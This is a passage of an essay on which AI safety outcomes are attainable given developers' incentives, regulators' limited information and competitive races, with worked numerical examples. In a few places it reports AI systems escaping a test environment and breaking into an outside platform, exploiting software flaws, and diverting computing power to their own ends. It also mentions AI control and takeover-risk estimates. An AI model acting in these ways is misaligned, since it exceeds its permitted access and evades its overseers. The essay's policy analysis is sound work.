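# Which AI safety outcomes are attainable, given developers' incentives and the limits of enforcement

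## Why developers and the public want different amounts of safety

An attainable AI safety outcome is a level of safety that results when AI companies act in their own interests and regulators see only part of what they do. It is usually lower than known techniques would allow. A company can reduce risk by testing a model for three more months or by keeping it off the market. Whether it does so depends on what it would lose by the delay and what would happen to it if it cut the testing short. Researchers who study attainable outcomes therefore take most of their terms from economics and game theory.

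A developer here is a company that trains general-purpose AI models. A large model is expensive to train, but the same model can then write software, summarise medical records or carry out tasks online for anyone who pays for access. A developer's safety effort is the money and computing power it uses, and the delays it accepts, to lower the chance of serious harm.

### The parties at the end of 2026

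Very few firms train the most capable models, known as frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the number at roughly five. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten in the United States alone and estimated that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Any count would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but whether it includes other firms depends on how one defines a frontier model.

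Many people use AI models through products made by other companies. A handful of models underpins applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence. A fault in one model can therefore appear in every product that depends on it. The businesses that make those products are the developers' customers, and they will pay for a model that works reliably for them, but they have much less reason to pay to protect people they have no dealings with.

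A regulator is a public body that sets, checks or enforces safety rules for developers. The European Union's regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it can enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, fine the developer, or request that it withdraw the model. However, the Commission describes technical talks with developers as the Office's "first tool of choice".

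US states have moved ahead of the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026 California's government recommended adding mandatory standards, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. These measures are still proposals, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). At the federal level, the Hoover Institution reported, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and barred anyone from reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts the fiscal year 2026 budget of the main federal evaluator,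 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at up to $10 million, and a single frontier model costs many times that.

Outside evaluators include research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, as well as cybersecurity and audit firms. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that they already have much of the relevant expertise but lack a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

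### What a safety outcome can mean

"Safer" can refer to several different quantities, and they do not always move together.

The gravest risk is a catastrophe. Lawmakers have tried to define one. A California bill vetoed in 2024 covered certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount. The EU's list of large-scale harms includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is much harder. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, and Faivre and Cen call the estimates inherently speculative. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk. AI developers' safety frameworks list the dangerous abilities a developer watches for and the safeguards that each one triggers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*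 found that these frameworks typically contain no such limits.

The rate of smaller incidents is easier to observe. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. Anyone can count reported incidents, but a rise in the count may only reflect better reporting. A low count is also weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that would have a different cause.

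Compliance with a standard is the easiest thing for a regulator to measure, because a developer either ran the required tests or did not, but it is only as useful as the standard itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier*, points out that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. A developer can fully meet a standard that leaves it these choices without making a catastrophe any less likely.

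### How much safety a developer buys

A developer deciding whether to put more effort into safety faces a trade-off. An extra month of testing lowers the risk but gives rivals a month of sales. The developer has to compare a certain loss with an uncertain harm, usually by calculating expected value. This means multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding up the products, so a 10% chance of losing $1 billion counts as a loss of $100 million.

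Suppose a developer is about to release a model that, without any safety effort, has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. The accident would cost $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $1 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Other people would bear the remaining $9 billion. The developer can spend on safety in blocks of $20 million, and each block halves the chance of the accident. The expected total cost is the spending on safety plus the expected loss from the accident.

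| Blocks of safety effort | Chance of accident | Spending ($ million) | Developer's expected total cost ($ million) | Everyone's expected total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 70 | 520 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 40 | 65 | 290 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 60 | 72.5 | 185 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 80 | 86.3 | 142.5 |
| 5 | 0.31% | 100 | 103.1 | 131.3 |
| 6 | 0.16% | 120 | 121.6 | 135.6 |

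The developer's own cost is lowest at two blocks. The second block costs $20 million and saves the developer an expected $25 million, but a third would cost the same and save it only $12.5 million. When everybody's losses are counted, the third block saves $125 million, and the total cost keeps falling through the fifth. A profit-seeking developer therefore leaves a 2.5% chance of an accident where the public would choose about 0.3%, even though nobody in this example is careless or malicious. The public would still accept some risk, because a sixth block would cost more than it saves.

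Economists call the $9 billion an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than the one whose choice causes it. Faivre and Cen note that Arthur Pigou analysed externalities in 1920, using industrial smoke as one example. An example from AI is a hospital whose records are stolen by thieves using a model the hospital never bought.

The table also shows a Pareto frontier, which is the set of options where one goal can improve only if another gets worse. Spending $40 million to reach a 2.5% chance is on that frontier. A developer that wasted half of its $40 million on useless tests and ended up at 5% would be off it, since $20 million buys the same result.

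### Why the private reasons fall short

The $1 billion in the example stands for real pressures on developers, who lose customers after a public failure and find it harder to win new ones with a damaged reputation. Developers respond to these pressures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists safety frameworks from a dozen of them, and in 2025 several applied stronger safeguards because a new model had set off an early warning or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a danger threshold. Most of the developers concerned have also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission. But the *International AI Safety Report* also cites a study that found developers had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which is roughly what one would expect from firms whose own reasons for safety are real but partial.

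Survival ought to be a developer's strongest reason to want safety. A factory owner can live upwind of the smoke, but a true catastrophe would also reach the people who run the AI company. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical paper on the race to build more powerful AI, departs from the textbook externality by modeling harm that falls on all the competitors alike. This shared risk narrows the gap between what developers and the public want but doesn't close it, because each developer counts its own destruction and still ignores everyone else's losses.

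Developers' potential gains from AI are also out of proportion to the losses they would bear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, quotes an anonymous expert who said that developers stand to earn trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the whole economy, but that nobody would hold them liable for the deaths if that AI led to human extinction. This is one person's opinion, but the reasoning is sound, because a firm can count the full profit when it weighs a risk, while its losses can't exceed its own ruin.

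Investors lose money in a disaster too, but that may not lead them to discipline developers enough. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some of a firm's computing capacity to their own ends. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the likelier a loss that hits many firms at once. Each investor demands compensation for exposure to that loss but takes its probability as given. An externality remains because each ignores the small amount that its own investment adds to the danger. Insurers are not yet much help in pricing the risk because, as Fortune's article noted, they have no trusted outside source on which to base an estimate of catastrophic risk.

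In principle, the public could want less safety effort than developers do. Externalities can be benefits, and Pigou's own examples included knowledge that spreads beyond the firm that produced it. A developer receives only part of the benefit its models create, and delay postpones that benefit for everybody. If the benefits to outsiders were large enough and the risks small enough, a cautious firm might test for longer than the public would like. The usual conclusion that developers underinvest in safety depends on the judgement that, for the gravest risks, the harms to outsiders outweigh the benefits to them. That seems right for anything close to a catastrophe, but nobody has measured either the harms or the benefits.

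### Rivals and hidden facts

The developer in the table chose alone. When several developers choose at the same time, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two developers would both prefer that they each test for three more months, because an accident at either firm frightens the customers of both. If a developer that tests alone loses the market, both release immediately, and neither can gain by waiting alone.

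The regulator cannot see the table. A developer has private information, meaning that it knows things about its models or conduct that the regulator does not. The developer knows whether it bought two blocks or five, while the regulator sees only the finished product and whatever documents come with it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from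 the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The regulator's tools

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out an early version of the toolkit for frontier models. They regarded self-regulation by the industry as an important first step that was unlikely to be enough. More recently *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) made the case for liability and standardised incident reports, on the ground that firms otherwise keep the gains from speed and pass the risk to everyone else. The basic instruments are these:

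- Disclosure rules oblige developers to publish or hand over what they know, such as test results and reports of incidents.
- A safety standard fixes the minimum effort or result that a developer must reach.
- In an audit, somebody independent checks whether the developer did what it reported.
- Fines put a price on breaking a rule, which the developer pays if the regulator finds out.
- Under a licence system the developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model.
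- Liability lets victims recover their losses in court, and so moves some of the $9 billion onto the developer's own books.
- With a subsidy the government pays part of the bill for safety; if it covered half the price of each block, the developer in the table would buy three blocks instead of two.

A policy tool can be adopted and still fail to produce the intended result. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about a framework for the United States that would have CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was unfinished by a deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's staff could keep up. In the invented case, the public wants five blocks of safety effort and the developer wants two, although five is technically feasible. Which outcomes can these tools bring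 about with real developers, real rivals and regulators who see only part of what goes on?

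## Technically possible, attainable and politically feasible outcomes

A level of AI safety can be feasible in one sense but not in another. An engineer who calls it feasible usually means that the techniques exist. An economist would ask whether developers would comply with the rule that requires it, and a legislator would ask whether the rule could pass.

### Definitions

The technical frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal combinations of safety and other goals that known techniques can achieve. A combination can be on the frontier even if no developer would choose it.

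The attainable set contains the outcomes that some workable rule can bring about when every party acts in its own interest. Each outcome must satisfy two constraints. Under the incentive constraint, a developer does at least as well by following the rule as by secretly breaking it. Under the participation constraint, the developer does at least as well by staying under the rule as by leaving its reach, for example by withdrawing its model from the country. The outer edge of the set is called the attainable frontier, or feasible policy frontier. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses similar conditions in a formal model of market entry, in which providers that break the requirements can expect no gain from entering, while every compliant provider can expect a profit after paying the entry fee.

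Political feasibility applies to rules rather than outcomes. A rule is politically feasible if a government can adopt it and keep it in force. The California bill of 2024 was not politically feasible, because the governor vetoed it, regardless of how it would have affected developers' incentives. New York City's law on hiring software is politically feasible, but the city can't tell which employers are breaking it.

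Every attainable outcome is technically possible, since no rule can get developers to do what nobody knows how to do. But an outcome can be politically feasible without being attainable or technically possible. For example, a legislature can pass a law that demands zero risk even if nobody knows how to achieve it.

### One developer, two answers

To make the definitions exact, suppose a developer can choose any level of safety effort, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything that known techniques offer). The chance of a catastrophe is 10% × (1 − s). Effort costs $500 million × s², so each equal increase costs more than the last. Going from 0 to 0.2 costs $20 million, while going from 0.8 to 1 costs $180 million. A catastrophe would cost $8 billion, of which the developer would bear $2 billion. No real developer can reduce the risk to zero, and nobody knows the true shape of the cost curve, but simple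 formulas make the effects of a rule change easy to follow.

In millions of dollars, everyone's expected total cost is now:

500s² + 800(1 − s)

At effort level s, a little more effort raises spending at a rate of 1,000 × s and lowers the expected loss at a rate of 800. The public gains from more effort until the two rates are equal at s = 0.8, where the remaining risk is 2%.

The developer does the same sum with only its own $2 billion at stake:

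500s² + 200(1 − s)

It stops where 1,000s equals 200, at s = 0.2, and leaves a risk of 8%.

| Safety effort s | Chance of catastrophe | Spending ($ million) | Developer's expected total cost ($ million) | Everyone's expected total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 20 | 180 | 660 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 80 | 200 | 560 |
| 0.6 | 4% | 180 | 260 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 320 | 360 | 480 |
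| 1 | 0% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Every row is technically possible. Without a regulator, only s = 0.2 is attainable, because a developer at any other level could lower its costs by moving to 0.2. A regulator can make other levels attainable by changing what the developer loses at each level. To hold the developer at 0.8, the regulator has to make the expected cost of cheating at least $180 million for the developer. The market also has to be worth at least that much to the developer, or the developer will leave.

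A standard of s costs the developer 500 × (s − 0.2)² million dollars more than its own choice would. A halfway standard of 0.5 costs it an extra $45 million, a quarter of the extra cost of 0.8. Everyone's total cost at 0.5 is $525 million, so the halfway standard delivers $135 million of the $180 million that the public could gain. These proportions depend on the formulas I've chosen for the example, but whenever safety gets steadily more expensive, the first steps beyond the developer's own choice are easy to enforce and do the most good.

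*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares the safety investment driven by profit with the investment that would be best for society. It uses a fuller economic model, in which business customers pay more for safer AI because failures cost them money. The economic model leaves out catastrophic risk, where the developer probably bears the smallest share of the loss.

### The second best

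Economists faced the problem of unattainable ideals long before AI. An efficient economy must meet several conditions, one of which is that the price of every good equals its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition can't be met, the others may no longer be worth meeting, so a government that can't meet them all should not generally try to meet as many as it can. *The General Theory of Second Best* (reprinted 1973) notes that economists in separate fields had kept rediscovering this theorem, and credits its name to James Meade.

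*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's illustration of an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change and a second monopoly that the government regulates. If the two monopolies' products are substitutes, the best regulated price is somewhat above marginal cost, where the textbook rule would set it. The first monopoly already charges too much, so people buy too little from it, and pricing the regulated product at marginal cost would draw still more customers away. Gradoz also gives the example of a cook who has forgotten the chocolate and should buy a cake from a bakery instead of following the rest of the recipe.

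The running example has a second best of its own. Imagine that the government could restrict who uses the model. The restriction would halve the damage from a catastrophe, to $4 billion in all and $1 billion for the developer, but users would lose $200 million in benefits. Everyone's expected total cost, in millions of dollars, would be:

| | Effort at the public's best level | Effort at the developer's own choice |
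|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 480 | 660 |
| Restriction | 520 | 565 |

The restriction would waste $40 million if the government could also dictate safety effort, but it saves $95 million if the government can't. It saves this much even though the developer, with less to lose, cuts its effort from 0.2 to 0.1 and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 8% to 9%. Someone who judged the policy only by safety effort, or by how closely it resembled the ideal policy, would reject it.

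Lipsey and Lancaster's result carries over to AI fairly well. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends the theorem to many other domains. According to the survey *Second‐Best Theory*, modern work starts from limits on a government's policy instruments and information, and AI regulators are short of both. However, the theorem is mainly a warning, because it gives no general method for finding the second-best policy, which depends on the details of each case.

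### Outcomes that survive self-interest

Contract theory, which developed in the 1970s and 1980s, explains where many of the constraints come from. It usually studies a principal, such as a government, that wants something done by an agent who knows more than the principal does. Contract theorists call an arrangement incentive-feasible if it satisfies both the incentive and participation constraints.

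Suppose a government wants two developers to run the same safety evaluation and offers to reimburse them. The evaluation costs one developer $10 million and the other $30 million, but only the developers know which is which. If the government pays whatever cost they report, the developer with the lower cost will report $30 million and keep the extra $20 million, which economists call an information rent. The government can pay both developers $30 million, or it can offer $10 million and get only one evaluation. It could pay each developer exactly its cost if it knew those costs, but without that information, this outcome isn't incentive-feasible.

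One can show that an outcome is unattainable without examining every rule a government might invent, a set that lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe as enormous. The notes give the standard method, which is to check only simple rules under which each party reports what it knows and has no reason to lie. This is enough because of the revelation principle, which several groups of economists developed between 1977 and 1981 and which states that any outcome a complicated rule can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by a rule of this simple kind.

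The principle assumes that the rule-maker can commit to its rule. A legislature can't fully do that, because the next one may repeal the law. A developer that expects repeal has less reason to pay for long-term compliance now, so doubts about whether a rule will last can reduce what it attains even while it is in force.

### Disorder and the abuse of power

A regulator strong enough to control developers may also misuse its power. *The new comparative economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) analyzes this trade-off between "disorder" and "dictatorship". Disorder is the harm that private parties do to one another, including theft, monopoly pricing and the bribery of courts. Dictatorship is harm by the state, or by people who use the state against others. The institutional possibility frontier consists of the institutions under which a society cannot reduce disorder without accepting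 more dictatorship. The efficient choice is the institution with the smallest total loss from disorder and dictatorship.

They place four ways of controlling business along this frontier, in order of increasing state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. To get honest information from companies that sell shares, for instance, a society can rely on the companies' need for a good reputation, let cheated investors sue, set up an agency to inspect the books, or have the state take over the sale of shares.

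For AI, disorder would include accidents and concealed test results, and dictatorship would include an official using a licensing system to protect established developers from new competitors. In the running example, raising the standard from 0.5 to 0.8 saves the public $45 million. If the regulator needed new powers to raise it, and abuse of those powers cost the public more than $45 million, the public would be better off with the standard at 0.5.

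The framework's treatment of enforcement is its most useful part for AI policy. Djankov and colleagues treat a rule and its enforcement as inseparable, so that a society adopting a rule also chooses the evasion and abuse expected to come with it, whereas economists often describe a rule first and then ask how well officials enforce it. They also argue that some societies have better options than others at every level of state power because of what they call civic capital, the ability of their members to cooperate. Civic capital is fixed in the short run, but public investment can raise it. Skilled evaluators and experienced regulators are probably the nearest equivalent in AI.

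Critics have doubted that the frontier is as smooth as it is usually drawn. Patriotism in wartime, for example, can make central planning work unusually well for a few years. Djankov and colleagues concede that price controls can increase both kinds of loss, through politicised pricing on one side and bribes and queues on the other. Critics also argue that institutions come in clusters, so a country can't simply swap one for another. The framework also adds disorder and dictatorship together in a single unit of loss, which is a serious difficulty for AI because there is no agreed way to weigh a small chance of mass deaths against a politicised licensing office.

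In philosophy, Wiens (2014) generalises the idea further in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*. He counts technology, institutions, money and people's motives as resources, and points out that a society must have enough of all of them at once. It might be able to build the institutions for a reform, or the political will, but not both, because each uses resources that the other needs. In AI policy, a fine large enough to change a developer's behaviour may be possible in principle, but a legislature might accept only smaller fines.

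Wiens also distinguishes feasibility from stability. A person can balance a spinning top on its point, but a nudge will knock it over. Political feasibility therefore has to include keeping a rule as well as adopting it. Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the feasibility frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term, and Cowen (2004) argues that feasibility is a matter of degree. Both are good reasons to treat the sharp boundary in the definitions as a simplification.

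### Better techniques and bigger budgets

Safety researchers who want to influence developers often use a simpler model, which Buck Shlegeris describes in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer will sacrifice only so much of an AI system's usefulness for safety, and within that limit it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. The sacrifice might be money or something else, such as a 20% slowdown in all of the developer's work.

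In this model, safety can increase in two ways. Better techniques push out the frontier, so the same sacrifice yields more safety. A developer with a larger safety budget moves along the frontier, at first by adopting measures that require little sacrifice and eventually by declining to train or release an AI model whose risks it can't control.

In the running example, the developer spends $20 million and leaves a risk of 8%. If researchers halved the cost of safety effort and the developer's budget stayed the same, the risk would fall to about 7.2%. But because each dollar would now reduce risk more, a developer that recalculated its best choice would spend $40 million and bring the risk down to 6%, which would take $80 million with the old techniques.

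Shlegeris thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. One fully shares the concern about catastrophe but is in a hurry, perhaps because it fears a less careful rival that is a year behind. The other cares less but will make concessions up to a fixed limit, for instance to keep valued employees from quitting. In that case, the employees choose the concessions, and they know enough to choose well.

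His objection to his own model concerns pressure from people with different beliefs or priorities. A developer under this pressure buys whatever satisfies them. If its staff complain without having thought much about the risks, it will choose the measures that calm them most cheaply. Outside assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their audience. Legislators have to pick countermeasures in advance, partly for how easily outsiders can verify them, and companies may lobby to change the list. The result can fall inside the technical frontier. A developer might raise its spending from $20 million to $80 million and put the extra $60 million into measures that impress its critics but prevent nothing. The risk would still be 8%, when the same money could have cut it to 6%.

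A legal cap on the risk itself would avoid this in principle, because the developer would look for the cheapest real reduction. Shlegeris doubts that such a cap would work. He expects developers to run roughly a 10% or 20% chance of an AI takeover each year, and he thinks governments that believed those figures would act much more drastically than by setting a cap. If a developer did meet the cap, he would distrust the risk assessment. His figures are a personal and very pessimistic forecast, but much of the objection holds without them, because a regulator that can't measure risk has to reward things it can see.

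Shlegeris therefore favours techniques that outsiders can evaluate and that still work when a company is not very sincere about them. His example is AI control, which covers methods for preventing harm even from an AI system that is trying to cause it. A technique that is slightly worse in theory may improve the best attainable outcome more than a better one that nobody outside the company can check.

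### Hard cases

Some outcomes are hard to classify, such as a technique that would make models much safer at a modest cost but that no developer adopts. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher David Estlund, in which dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy but you will almost certainly never do it. Estlund counts an action as feasible if a person who tried and didn't give up would tend to succeed. Zofia Stemplowska, another philosopher, counts it as feasible if some conceivable incentive would lead the person to try, with a good chance of success, even if nobody can offer that incentive. The unused technique is feasible on both accounts.

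Fewer outcomes are attainable than technically possible, because a workable rule must be able to supply the incentive. A safer outcome is attainable if a realistic fine or subsidy would get developers to use the technique, even though no government has yet acted. If no realistic measure would, the outcome is only technically possible. Carey argues that people use judgements of feasibility for several purposes, including prediction and blame. Here, calling an outcome "unattainable" is a prediction. The developer in the running example will choose 0.2 if left alone, but critics can fairly point out that it could have chosen 0.8.

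Nobody can properly check whether employers comply with New York City's law on hiring software. Since July 2023, the law has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain software that screens job applicants, and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because some may not have used such software. The law covers software only if it carries enough weight in the hiring decision, and employers judge that for themselves, so two firms with the same product can have different duties. The city relied on complaints and had no power to look for violations itself.

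Later evidence supports this. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller added that the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

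Audits are technically possible and the law was politically feasible, but getting every employer that uses such software to audit it is not attainable under this law. It might be attainable if a higher level of government regulated the software vendors, many of which the city can't reach, or if inspectors had the right to examine employers' systems. An outcome is unattainable only if no workable rule would produce it, and the failure of one law is weak evidence of that.

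The hiring law also illustrates the second-best problem. An employer that publishes a bad audit may give evidence to people who want to sue it for discrimination, and no federal body has offered protection to employers that publish. *Null Compliance* concludes that employers have a strong incentive to remain ignorant. A duty to publish could discourage the testing it was meant to reveal if imposed on its own, even if it would be valuable alongside inspections and legal protection.

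The last difficulty is that the same rule can lead to two equilibria. Two rival developers may each be willing to test for longer only if the other does. Long testing by both is then an equilibrium, but so is quick release by both. Long testing belongs to the attainable set because it satisfies the incentive and participation constraints, but a government that adopts the rule may get quick releases instead.

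Suppose an ambitious rule leads each developer to s = 0.8 in one equilibrium and 0.2 in the other, and officials think the two are equally likely. The expected total cost is $570 million per developer, halfway between $480 million and $660 million. A modest rule that reliably holds each developer at 0.5 costs $525 million per developer. Officials who can't influence which equilibrium the developers reach should therefore choose the modest rule.

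## How competition limits the safety that developers choose

So far the developer in the running example has had no rivals. Rivals lead it to choose less safety, both because part of the externality now falls on them and because a developer that arrives first takes customers from the rest. Economists call this race to arrive first a contest.

### Two developers instead of one

Suppose a second developer has the same costs and the same 10% × (1 − s) chance of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe still costs $8 billion, but each developer now bears $2 billion of it, no matter which one causes it.

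If the two developers chose a level of effort, s, together, they would count $4 billion of the loss. More effort would lower their expected loss at a rate of 400 and raise their spending at a rate of 1,000 × s, so they would choose s = 0.4, where the two rates are equal. A developer that chooses alone counts only its own $2 billion of the loss and chooses s = 0.2.

Suppose safety effort slows development, and a developer loses $10 million in profit to its rival for every 0.1 by which its effort exceeds the rival's. Each developer then raises its effort only until the marginal cost, 1,000s + 100, equals the marginal benefit, 200, at s = 0.1. Because both choose the same effort, neither gets ahead and no profit moves.

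| Who chooses | Safety effort s | Chance of catastrophe from each developer | Expected cost to each developer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 0.4 | 6% | 320 |
| Each alone, without a contest | 0.2 | 8% | 340 |
| Each alone, with a contest | 0.1 | 9% | 365 |

Each developer would save $45 million if a common rule (one limit that binds all competing developers at once) held both at 0.4. But if one developer moved to 0.4 alone, its expected cost would rise to $410 million, because it would pay for the effort, lose customers and still face the danger from its rival's model.

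The public counts the whole $8 billion and still wants a safety level of 0.8, but competition makes that level harder to attain. A developer without a rival gains $180 million by secretly dropping from 0.8 to the level it prefers. With a rival, it gains $245 million, because cheating also wins customers. An expected penalty of $180 million is enough to keep a lone developer at 0.8, but it would keep each of two competing developers only at 0.7.

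### More firms and more risk

Later models of AI races build on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford. In its model, n teams each have a random capability between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is "enmity", which equals 1 when a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

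In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but delays arrival. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. One likely reason is that a firm's safety spending protects people only if that firm wins, and each new entrant makes that less likely.

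The model also predicts that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms still race. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win, Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

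Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose that whoever wins, AGI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $60 billion, and a 30% chance of paying the winner $100 billion. On average, a firm loses $12 billion if it wins (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60) and $42 billion if a rival wins (0.7 × 60). Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody build AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

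Doubling the damage to $120 billion does not change this choice, because winning is then worth −$54 billion and losing −$84 billion, which is still a gap of $30 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives a similar general result for the timing of deployment. The loss appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out, so making the catastrophe bigger does not deter anyone. In the invented case, this depends on the risk being the same whoever wins. A firm that could lower the risk by holding back would have a reason to do so, though perhaps a weak one.

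Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources also lower the chance of disaster, because developers can put more into safety alongside their work on capability. Above that number, extra resources raise the chance of disaster. One plausible explanation is that a firm will spend something to protect AGI if it expects AGI to be worth having, but cares mostly about who gets there first if it expects a loss. A limit on computing power could therefore make disaster more likely in an industry with few firms. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

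The same reasoning can explain why AI executives warn about the race while taking part in it. In January 2026, when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, replied, "I think so." Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Six months later, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. These statements fit the models well, but they are weak evidence of what the companies would do, since people risk little by favouring a pause that nobody expects to happen.

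### Gan's model of the last stretch

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the two forces in a model of a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can do a developer's coding and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts. Each developer puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers.

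The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe arrives, given that it has not yet happened. In this model it is:

hazard = e^(−S) × [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress]

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. h(F) is the hazard from having models of that capability for a month, and k(F) is the hazard from each further increase in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. At the baseline, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of safety research reduces the hazard by about 8% at a given capability and rate of progress. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

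Delay gives developers time to learn more about safety before they build the most dangerous models, but it also lengthens their exposure to models that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in H from one more month of delay. At the racing pace, an extra month for everybody lowers H by 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through added exposure. The net fall of a little over 0.08 would lift the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25% to about 27%.

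A developer's payoff is the product of three things:

chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (B + Π × chance of winning)

B is what the developer is worth at the end of the takeoff even if it loses the contest for commercial leadership, and Π is the prize for winning. Arriving early improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it, because customers can switch to a later model.

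The calibration has three developers, a discount rate of 3% a year and a prize three times B. Computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Another input rests on the group's judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that chance to 40%. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that putting 50% into research is an equilibrium. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

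The 18 months and the 75% are therefore assumptions about a scenario. The model can show how they change when the rules of the race change.

If one of the three developers slows down by a month on its own, H falls by only V/3, because that developer controls a third of the industry's hazard. The delay reduces the developer's payoff by 0.25% through discounting and by another 2.5% through worse odds of winning, so it slows down only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, or V is at least 8.25%. Under a common rule, all three slow down together, H falls by the full V, and nobody's odds get worse. The industry then accepts the delay if V is at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

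For any number of developers N, the race settles where

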